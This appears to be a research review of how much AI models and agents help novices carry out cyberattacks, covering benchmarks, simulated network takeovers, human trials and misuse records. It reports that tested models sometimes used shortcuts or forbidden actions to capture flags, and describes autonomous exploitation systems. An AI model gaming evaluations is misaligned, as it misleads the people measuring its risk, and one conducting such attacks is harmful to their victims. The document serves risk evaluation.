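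Heelan's agents did much better than those in *ExploitGym*, where defences stopped most exploits. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that agents make defences that work by making exploitation tedious useless, because they can keep improving an exploit. The *ExploitGym* figures don't support a claim that strong, at least for the models of that spring. But they come from a single two-hour attempt at each of hundreds of flaws, some of them probably useless to an attacker, whereas Heelan gave each agent ten runs at one flaw that turned out to be powerful. An attacker can also concentrate on a promising flaw, so *ExploitGym*'s lower average is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the best one available.

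Heelan also criticised evaluations for relying on contest puzzles, artificial environments and old flaws. He asked AI companies to report how many tokens they had used to attack real, difficult targets and how many exploits this had produced.

### Captured tokens and simulated networks

Contest puzzles have lost most of their value as a measure of the best models. The clearest example is Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four professional capture-the-flag contests. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had the best score two years earlier, at 12.5%. hugobowne's *Cybench* reproduces results from the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt.

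The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on its own, harder puzzles. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Decoder later reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's tests and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

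The AI Security Institute also measures the length of a task by the estimated time a human expert would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the institute could no longer measure their limit properly.

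A model can also capture a flag with a trick that would not work on a real target. The Decoder reports that when the institute checked five models for cheating, all of them sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions to get the flag. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A study of novices that counts flags would need to check how people obtained them. Otherwise, it could credit a model with uplift for finding a mistake in the experiment.

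To test whole operations, the institute builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", an agent that already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten and also completed a second range that no model had solved before.

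The newest official result is from 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

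The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because the range has no defenders, it does not test the risk that Heelan thought would make operations harder to automate. It does show that agents can now do much more than write exploits. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

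### Older tools on the same tasks

OSS-Fuzz, an older tool, has in a sense already solved every CyberGym task, because it found the flaws and produced the reference inputs without needing a description of them. But it had Google's computers, and Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing to reveal a flaw in an OSS-Fuzz project. An agent that takes minutes is far more useful, so a baseline for these tasks has to specify a time limit.

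About 30% of TrendAI's successful inputs came from fuzzing and from altering earlier inputs, with no calls to a language model, and each took less than two minutes. That is more than the best agent managed in the original *CyberGym* paper. But 30% is not a suitable baseline for a novice, because the fuzzer started from a collection of over 15,500 inputs that had already worked on related flaws, which someone who downloaded an ordinary fuzzer would not have. TrendAI keeps adding to this collection from its system's own successes, including those of its language models.

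There is much less evidence on exploits. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws and vulnerability scanners exploited none. Scanners mainly look for known weaknesses, so they were a weak comparison. The survey also says that older exploit generation needed source code and days of computation. However, Mayhem did not need source code, and the 2011 system averaged about two minutes per exploit.

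Language-model systems show a smaller advantage when they are compared with a stronger baseline. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports that its system generated about 35% more exploits than the state of the art.

Nobody appears to have run Mayhem or a similar solver-based system on a large agent benchmark. *ExploitGym* reports scores only for language models, and notes that older generators often assume a particular kind of flaw, a fixed memory layout or missing defences. Such generators would probably do badly on its browser and kernel tasks, but they might work on some of its 520 ordinary programs, so a trial would be worthwhile. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on security agents, found that 36% of papers compared agents with tools that do not use AI,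 and only 12% compared them with people.

### From a model's score to uplift

Benchmarks test a model without a human user, so their scores do not measure uplift. Researchers also choose the target, get the software running, write the instructions and, in *ExploitGym*, supply an input that triggers the flaw, all of which a novice would have to do alone. Heelan wrote the programs that checked whether each exploit worked, which requires knowing what a working exploit should be able to do.

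The score becomes more relevant as the agent needs less direction. Suppose a novice's only contribution is to start the agent. Let *m* be the agent's success rate on its own, and *a* the probability that the novice can get hold of it, set it up and give it the task. If that fails, the novice falls back on whatever they could do without it, with success rate p₀. Then

**p₁ = a·m + (1 − a)·p₀**

and subtracting p₀ gives

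**uplift = a(m − p₀)**

A hypothetical agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a novice without it succeeds 5% of the time. Uplift is 7.5 percentage points if one novice in ten can set the agent up and 67.5 points if nine in ten can, even though the agent's score is the same. The formula is a simplification, since people can also help or misdirect an agent. But once nearly everyone can operate the agent, uplift is close to the agent's score minus the baseline. In RAND's retest, an agent solved each challenge from prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, which suggests that nearly everyone can already operate an agent for some tasks.

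The score in the formula has to come from the model that the novice can use. With default safeguards on, GPT-5.5 scored zero on *ExploitGym*, so a novice with an ordinary account would have gained nothing from it on those tasks unless they could get around the filters. A novice could avoid such filters by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US and British institutes now test open-weight models on exploit writing too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

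Price is not much of an obstacle for simpler tasks. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, the leading model in November scored 80% at $3.66 per test, and another scored 75% at $0.05 per test.

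## Experiments with people

Benchmarks measure only m in the formula uplift = a(m − p₀). Researchers have to give people tasks to measure a novice's baseline (p₀) and their chance of getting the agent to work (a), and few have done so for cyberattacks. The earliest relevant experiment did not involve a language model.

### Untrained helpers for an automatic system

Mechanical Phish found more vulnerabilities at DEF CON when expert hackers gave it inputs to start from. In *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues tested whether people with no training could do the same. They modified Mechanical Phish so that it could send small tasks to people over the internet, and called the new system HaCRS, for human-assisted cyber reasoning system.

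The helpers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They needed a success rate above 95% but no knowledge of computing. Each worker saw a text-based program, a short description of its purpose, records of earlier sessions and some suggested words to type. Workers tried to make the program run code that no earlier input had reached, and an on-screen score showed their progress. The researchers kept technical terms out of the instructions. HaCRS passed the workers' inputs to its fuzzer, which altered them in search of a crash.

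In all, 183 workers completed 802 tasks at a total cost of about $1,100. Each task paid $1 to $4, plus a small bonus for reaching extra code. The researchers also recruited five computing professionals who knew programming but not security. They then compared six set-ups on 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, running each set-up for eight hours.

| Set-up | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
| --- | --- |
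| Untrained workers alone | 0 |
| Untrained workers and the five professionals | 1 |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 |

Adding people to the full automatic system raised the number of crashes from 36 to 56. The extra crashes came from programs whose purpose a person could understand, such as a tic-tac-toe game. The automatic tools never won a round, but the workers won quickly and chose to play again. HaCRS then replaced that choice with a different menu option, which crashed the program.

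The workers could not have done this alone. In the median program, they reached 47% of the code, slightly more than the fuzzer's 43%, but they crashed nothing, probably because they were using the programs as intended.

The gain of 20 programs shows what people added to a machine. Uplift is the reverse, what a machine adds to people:

**people's contribution = 56 − 36 = 20**

**machine's contribution = 56 − 1 = 55**

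The 55 is weak evidence of uplift for novice attackers, despite its size. The researchers set up and ran the system, which could crash 36 of the programs with no help, and the workers only typed into programs that it had chosen for them. A novice with a copy of Mechanical Phish would have had to set it up and run it too. The study also counted crashes rather than exploits, and the flaw in the tic-tac-toe game was of a type that usually only stops a program.

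Workers also varied a great deal. The best one completed 67 tasks and contributed to 28 crashes, 8 of which the automatic tools had not found by themselves. The average worker contributed to 0.3 crashes. The results of a small study of novices could therefore depend heavily on whether it included one unusually good person.

### Meta's employees and a fixed order

Experiments with language models test what the model adds to what a person can do. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early one, from June 2023, in which people with varying amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games with the help of either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources.

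*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that Meta ran with 62 of its employees before releasing Llama 3 405B, its largest open model that year. Half were experts in offensive security. Meta called the other half novices, but they had technical backgrounds, so they were probably far more comfortable with computers than most beginners.

Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: exploring the network, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

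Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with it and saved less than 2 minutes on each. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. No novice finished all four phases in either hour. One participant was reassured that the model was as bad at these challenges as they were.

A bigger sample would not have fixed the main problem, which is that everyone used the model second. Let u be the true effect of the model and o the effect of going second. The study measured

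**second hour − first hour = u + o**

and cannot separate the two. People may do better in the second hour because they have just practised, which would make the model look more useful than it is. They may also do worse because they are tired. Wan and colleagues point out that some sessions overran into people's meetings, and that some participants let the model finish long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. Both would make the model look less useful. The direction of the overall bias is unclear.

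The usual solution is a crossover design, in which half of the participants use the model first. The difference between working with and without the model is then u + o for one half and u − o for the other, which average to u. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this kind of design to study whether AI helps freelance developers repair vulnerabilities. Its researchers calculated that they needed 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect.

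In a crossover, someone who learns a technique from the model in the first hour will still know it in the second, so the hour without the model no longer measures what they can do unaided. This matters most for novices, who have the most to learn.

Meta's result was reasonable evidence that Llama 3, used as a chatbot, did not greatly improve its employees' hacking ability. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could have detected only a large effect. We can't infer much from it about current models, which are far better and can run the commands themselves.

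### The RAND trial

The RAND trial avoided the order problem by giving AI to only half of its 157 participants. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it to study attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026, with novices and more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The participants with AI used chatbots based on models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

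Participants had eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of linked steps ending in a complete attack. The tasks included operating on a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

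#### How 18 points can be insignificant

An effect of 18 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size has trouble detecting it. Suppose the 157 people formed four groups of about 40: novices with and without AI, and technical participants with and without AI. Suppose also that AI raised the novices' completion rate from 40% to 58%. Only the 18-point difference comes from RAND, and the other numbers are invented. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial, would be

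**√(0.40 × 0.60 / 40 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 40) ≈ 0.11**

or 11 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it would run from about −4 to 40 points. This trial could not distinguish a slightly harmful model from one that doubled the novices' completion rate.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. In this example, it is a little over a third. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 120 novices in each group. If the completion rates were 10% and 28% instead, about 70 in each group would be enough, but the trial had that many novices with AI only if nearly everyone in it was a novice.

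The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors from two estimates. The gap between 18 and 5 points is 13 points, and with similar invented numbers its interval would run from about −17 to 43. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may narrow differences in skill, as other studies have found, but they present their evidence as limited.

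On the harder chains, almost everyone in both groups failed, so completion rates could not show whether AI helped people get further. The rates are still evidence that 2025 chatbots did not help many people complete an attack. If none of 78 people succeeds, for example, the true success rate is probably below 4%.

Trials in other fields have had the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet.

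#### Smaller steps

Experiments can detect smaller effects by counting steps toward an attack instead of complete attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks based on what a "script kiddie", an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools, might try. The novices worked either with code from mid-2025 language models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

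That result is statistically significant evidence of uplift from a study with a quarter as many people as RAND's. But the overall effect was no longer significant when Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight results. An extra step is also worth much less to an attacker than a finished attack, because someone who gets from step three to step four of a seven-step attack still has nothing they can use.

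RAND also found signs that AI helped with the early steps, as novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The older exploit generators could not have helped in this way. The 2011 system, which could turn a flaw into an exploit, could not explain a confusing instruction or suggest what to try next.

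Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was significant, and both are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly who would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the average speed of the AI group.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the 78 participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those (roughly 16 people) had to follow up three or more times. Leaving the safeguards on was right for measuring what a novice can do with an ordinary account, but it means the trial's uplift figures depend on the refusal policies of 2025 as well as the models' abilities.

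### What the retest changed

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, its practical message was already out of date. In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, needed less than an hour even for the challenges that nearly all the participants had failed to solve in eight hours. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

The models were better than those of 2025, but how they were used had also changed. A person using a chatbot has to copy its suggestions into a terminal, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem accurately, and a novice can get stuck at any of these steps. An agent does all of this itself. The researchers wrote simple prompts and otherwise intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

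People can make a model's results worse. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, but the models alone often did better than novices using them. If the same is true of hacking, a trial that gives novices a chatbot will underestimate what they could do with an agent that needs less input from them.

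The trial and the retest used the same challenges, so it makes sense to combine them. On the harder chains, the trial suggests that p₀ is close to 0, and the retest suggests that m is high. If m is close to 1, then

**uplift = a(m − p₀) ≈ a**

If just three in ten novices can get the agent to work, the uplift on these challenges is about 30 percentage points, much larger than any uplift the trial found on them.

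This estimate is built from two studies, though, and no randomised trial has confirmed it. Solving each challenge once also doesn't show that the agent would succeed nearly every time. In one case, an agent built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution, which makes it easier to recognise a stalled process and keep going, whereas a novice might assume that the attack had failed.

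Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would find installing Claude Code daunting, but they note that a chatbot can help with that too. A bigger limitation is that nobody was watching for the attack or trying to stop it. The retest is therefore strong evidence about novices attacking unpatched, undefended machines, but weaker evidence about other cases.

Agents have continued to improve since then, as the Astra models' results on the AI Security Institute's hardest range show. But no randomised trial of novices using 2026 agents to attack systems appears to have come out since June. The only comparison of people using agents with people working alone comes from a contest without random assignment.

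### Who gains most?

Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, held a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest in November 2025. The contest had 36 challenges in nine areas of security, at four levels of difficulty. The company's analysis, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not.

About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

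SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion to RAND's hint that novices gain most. But the contest results depend on whether teams are compared by how many challenges they solved or by how fast they solved them. The team counts in the second column are calculated from the total of 120.

| Teams compared | AI teams in the group | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human teams |
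| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 120 | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 30 | 2.8 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 12 | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 6 | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The advantage in solve rate was largest when weaker teams were included, which fits RAND's result. The advantage in speed was largest among the top teams. RAND's speed estimates were in the opposite direction but were not significant.

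It is unclear whether AI speeds up or slows down weaker teams. Hack The Box reports that AI teams as a whole were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average in the same contest. SecurityBrief reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because their agents got stuck in loops.

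A more basic problem with these comparisons is that Hack The Box ranked the AI teams by their results with AI, then compared the top 5% of them with the top 5% of human teams. The top AI group could therefore have included beginners with an excellent agent and left out experts with a poor one. The company would have needed to measure people's skill before the contest to find out whether skilled people gain more. The figure of 4.1 times also comes from only about six AI teams.

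Teams also chose whether to use AI. In November 2025, connecting an agent to a contest took some technical ability, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or motivated to begin with, which would explain some of their advantage. The challenges were designed for professionals, so the teams may not have resembled novices.

Contest results from recent years are also no longer a safe record of what people can do without language models. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut* analyses six years of logs from a security contest platform and finds signs that, from 2023, people solved challenges differently, including ones that had previously taken a long time. The logs do not prove that language models were responsible.

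#### Ratios and differences

Hack The Box calculated the figure of 3.2 times by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve one challenge, a ratio of 1.2. On a second, much harder challenge, the rates are 1% and 0.2%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.1, but the average AI team solves only about 1.2 times as many challenges as the average human team. This method stops easy challenges from dominating the result, but it can make a tiny difference on a hard one look important.

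Choosing between ratios and percentage points can also change which tasks appear to benefit most from AI. On the contest's "very easy" challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, while on the "easy" ones the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. AI therefore helped more with the easy challenges by ratio (3.4 times, against 2.2), but more with the very easy ones in percentage points (24, against 14). The same choice arises in studies that compare novices with experts, because the two groups start from different success rates. Percentage points are usually more useful for estimating risk, since they translate directly into additional successful attacks.

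Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells cybersecurity training, and its report advises employers to retrain junior staff, invest in AI skills and retain their experts. A finding that AI is powerful but works best for well-trained people helps sell training, which is a reason to give more weight to the report's numbers than to its interpretation of them.

Better evidence on this question is scarce. In Che and colleagues' study, people below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had code from a language model. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help.

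Evidence from ordinary programming is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People with more expertise in the subject got the agent to do more work per instruction, but people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the data cover only people who had managed to install it.

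Overall, the studies tend to suggest that weaker participants gain more in success rates, while experts may gain more in speed. Success rates matter more for the risk from novices, because a novice who succeeds for the first time is a new threat, unlike an expert who could already break in and now does so four times faster.

### What the control groups could use

None of these studies reports giving its control group an automatic exploit generator. Meta's participants had search engines, and Che and colleagues' control group had the internet. RAND's summary of its trial describes the control groups only as having no AI access.

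A control group with internet access could download older tools for free, including fuzzers, Metasploit and many published exploits. But someone with an hour to complete an unfamiliar attack may not know that such tools exist, or may not be able to get one running. These studies therefore measure what people did with the tools they happened to find, not what they could have done with a suitable tool and instructions for using it.

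Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already make possible. Under this definition, a comparison with people who were not using the best conventional tools could overstate a model's effect.

The review site PREreview summarises the proposal as calling for three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. RAND's two publications together cover all three, but the people used chatbots from 2025, while the AI alone was an agent from 2026. HaCRS came closer to this design in 2017 by testing people, a machine, and the two combined on the same programs. It is the only one of these experiments to combine untrained people with a system from the Cyber Grand Challenge, but it went only as far as finding crashes.

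Testing whether automatic exploit generation changes the baseline would require three groups of novices: one with web access, one with web access and an exploit generator, and one with a language model. All three would need the same targets, time and basic instructions. If the exploit generator barely improved the novices' results, researchers could leave it out of later control groups. If it helped a lot, existing studies would have set p₀ too low for any task the tool could handle.

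The tasks would also have to give the older tools a fair chance. A solver-based system might do well on a small program with a stack overflow but would be no use for exploring a network. RAND's attack chains combined several kinds of task, so an exploit generator could have helped with only part of the work.

A smaller study could show in more detail where beginners get stuck. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework on capture-the-flag tasks. A single case with no comparison group cannot measure uplift, but close observation can show whether a person is struggling with the installation, the instructions or the attack itself. This would help explain the value of a in a larger trial.

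Trials take long enough that the models in them are usually out of date by publication. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, report that researchers are developing shared libraries of versioned tasks and test environments, which would make studies easier to repeat. A control group's results stay useful longer than those of the group with AI. RAND could test new agents on its old challenges and compare their results with people's from months before, without recruiting anyone. If its trial had also included a group with an exploit generator, every new model could now be compared with that group too.

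## Attack tools already available and recorded misuse of AI

People who cannot write an exploit can often use someone else's. Security researchers and attackers publish exploit code for known vulnerabilities. Frameworks such as Metasploit let users run many exploits with one set of commands, and criminals sell or rent similar kits. Attack services require even less skill, since the customer only chooses a target and pays. For most novices, these tools and services are a more realistic baseline than a solver-based exploit generator, because their makers intended other people to use them.

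### How much existing tools could already do

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches by the US telecoms company Verizon, compares what attackers ask AI to do with what existing software does. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue also lists known attack software and the techniques each program uses, so Verizon could count how many programs already used each technique these users had sought help with.

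The median observed technique had 55 known programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, which Verizon defined as having at most one known program. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up methods that defenders already knew how to detect.

The count is good evidence that AI was not giving attackers new methods, but much weaker evidence about p₀, because a method can be decades old and still be too hard for a particular person. It doesn't show that a typical novice had 55 alternatives to Claude, because the catalogue includes malware that government hacking groups keep to themselves, and a technique such as disguising a malicious file is only one part of an attack. Verizon itself thinks AI has made familiar techniques available to less sophisticated attackers who could not have carried them out before.

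Phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques that the banned users sought help with, but its share of initial break-ins in Verizon's own breach data has barely changed in recent years. Like Lukošiūtė and Swanda, Verizon suspects that better-written messages are not enough to fool more victims. Its data cover organisations, so they would not show any increase in fraud against individuals.

The practical baseline also changes as defenders respond. Attackers appear to be relying less on Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals have long misused, because defenders have got better at detecting it. More attackers now get in through desktop-sharing software and employees' VPN connections. An old copy of a well-known attack tool might therefore be much less useful to a novice than it was to its original users.

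Free exploit code has a different problem. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release of patches for two flaws in PHP on 21 October. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated. If K of N published exploits work, someone who tries them in random order will need this many attempts on average to find a working one:

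**(N + 1) / (K + 1)**

If five of the exploits online work, a person needs about two attempts to find one when there are ten to choose from, and about 50 when there are 300. AI-generated junk can therefore lower p₀ for people who depend on published code. A trial today might find more uplift partly because other people's models have made the free alternatives harder to use.

Services for hire complicate the comparison further, because they let people benefit from a model without using one. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker of reported attacks, includes a case of someone who used AI in a business that supplied customers with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The customers did not need to write code. A trial that gives the model to half of its novices would miss this effect, since anyone in either group could be a customer.

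### What became of the exploit generators

Mayhem was closed-source, but the builders of Mechanical Phish published its code after the Cyber Grand Challenge. The most widely used part was angr, a library for analysing compiled programs, which made up about 70% of the system's code. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that preparing for the contest made angr much faster and more reliable, and that laboratories and companies around the world have since used it in other research. But angr is a set of components for programmers who want to write their own analyses, so a user can't simply give it the name of a target and get back an exploit.

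Shoshitaishvili and colleagues use "research-quality code" to mean academic software that demonstrates an idea but is almost unusable outside an experiment. They say it causes a lot of suffering among the industry developers who try to adopt it. A novice would presumably do worse than these professionals.

Even the team that built Mechanical Phish needed specialised knowledge to run it. Some of DARPA's contest tools needed a modified operating system and ran only inside a 32-bit virtual machine. The team spent several person-weeks getting these virtual machines to work with the software that managed its servers, and updates to that software kept breaking the team's code. One practice session began while the central database was offline, so team members started components by hand and tracked the work on paper. An outsider with a copy of the code would have lacked the team's knowledge of how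 the parts fitted together.

There is little public evidence about whether unskilled attackers used solver-based exploit generators. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a state-sponsored group that connected Claude to open-source security-testing tools, but it does not mention anyone using a solver-based generator. We would expect this whether or not anyone had used one, because it is usually impossible to tell from a finished exploit whether a person or a solver wrote it. The generator also runs on the attacker's own computer, so no AI company has a log of its use, and a novice who gave up because they couldn't install it would leave no trace.

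Attack tools built on language models show that little can be inferred from a lack of recorded misuse. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, tracks 154 open-source frameworks that use AI agents to attack systems. Investigators have seen only 14 of them (9%) in real attacks, by 26 groups of attackers, and have tied seven to confirmed breaches. The share is this low even though most of the tools are much easier to use than Mechanical Phish and investigators are actively looking for them.

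Suppose Mechanical Phish and the seven finalists' systems from the AI Cyber Challenge each had the same 9% chance of turning up. The probability of seeing none of them would be

**0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47**

or about even. The real chance of seeing an older tool is probably lower, so the absence of reports tells us very little. The difficulty of running these systems is better evidence that few novices used them.

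#### The patch method returns

Attackers now use the idea behind the 2008 work on patches, with language models in place of the solver. According to Otto, Google found a system it calls "exploit_agent", which continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch. When a fix appears, the system infers the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement. Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish.

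Unlike the 2008 system, the new one also attacks real targets. Stolen data on one of its servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and removing rival attackers' software.

This combination suggests that whoever built the system was skilled, but the people who run it may need much less skill. One file shows the user where to enter the access keys for the AI models, and Google's report refers to the "low barrier to entry" of such frameworks. The report does not identify the operators or say how much they knew.

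### Google's catalogue of 12,000 attempts

The largest published collection of AI misuse in cyberattacks contains little information about novices. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group. According to the introduction, the attempts came from more than 20 countries. A later passage shows that these are the countries of known advanced persistent threats, which are hacking groups that often work for governments. Members of such groups are unlikely to be beginners, and the paper doesn't break down the attempts by skill.

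In most recorded cases, people asked AI for help with ordinary parts of an attacker's job, such as researching published vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malware, writing more persuasive emails and finding sensitive documents among stolen files. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 let attackers work faster and at larger scale, rather than transforming what they could do.

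They then used the catalogue, together with other incident records and expert advice, to decide which AI abilities to test. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks. The paper refers to seven, though its main list names six: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system so that it stops working), intercepting communications, attacks on databases through websites, and the use of previously unknown flaws.
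2. Divide each attack into stages and estimate what each stage costs an attacker in time, effort and knowledge, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. The stages that hold attackers back most are the bottlenecks.
3. Design tests of how much a model could reduce the cost of each bottleneck.
4. Combine the results, giving more weight to common or critical attacks and stages.

In simplified form, the final score is

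**Σ wₛ(cₛ − c′ₛ)**

where cₛ is the cost of stage s without AI, c′ₛ is its cost with AI, and wₛ is the weight given to that stage. This resembles the uplift formula, with costs in place of success rates. It also makes the baseline explicit, because nobody can calculate the score without knowing cₛ. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest human performance or non-AI tools as possible comparisons, so an automatic exploit generator could supply cₛ for the stages it covers.

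They did not make that comparison, though. The published results are success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash working alone on 50 new challenges, along with a chart of the stages where costs might fall. The model solved 12 challenges, though today's models are far stronger. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and adapting to a target's security, but only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. If AI reduces costs mostly outside exploitation, a baseline taken from exploit generators will miss most of its effect.

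### Do the records show novices gaining skill?

AI developers have better information than most investigators because they can read what an attacker asked for. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, using an extended version of the data it gave Verizon. They gave each account a risk score out of 100 by summing measures of the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

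The score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it does not measure uplift. Guru and colleagues added the score's components instead of multiplying them so that an account would still stand out when one component was missing or unclear. As a result, an experienced criminal with an important victim can score highly even if Claude contributed little. The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

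Their evidence on skill is more relevant. They found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28 squared is about 0.08). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do work inside a victim's network for people who previously lacked the knowledge to do it themselves.

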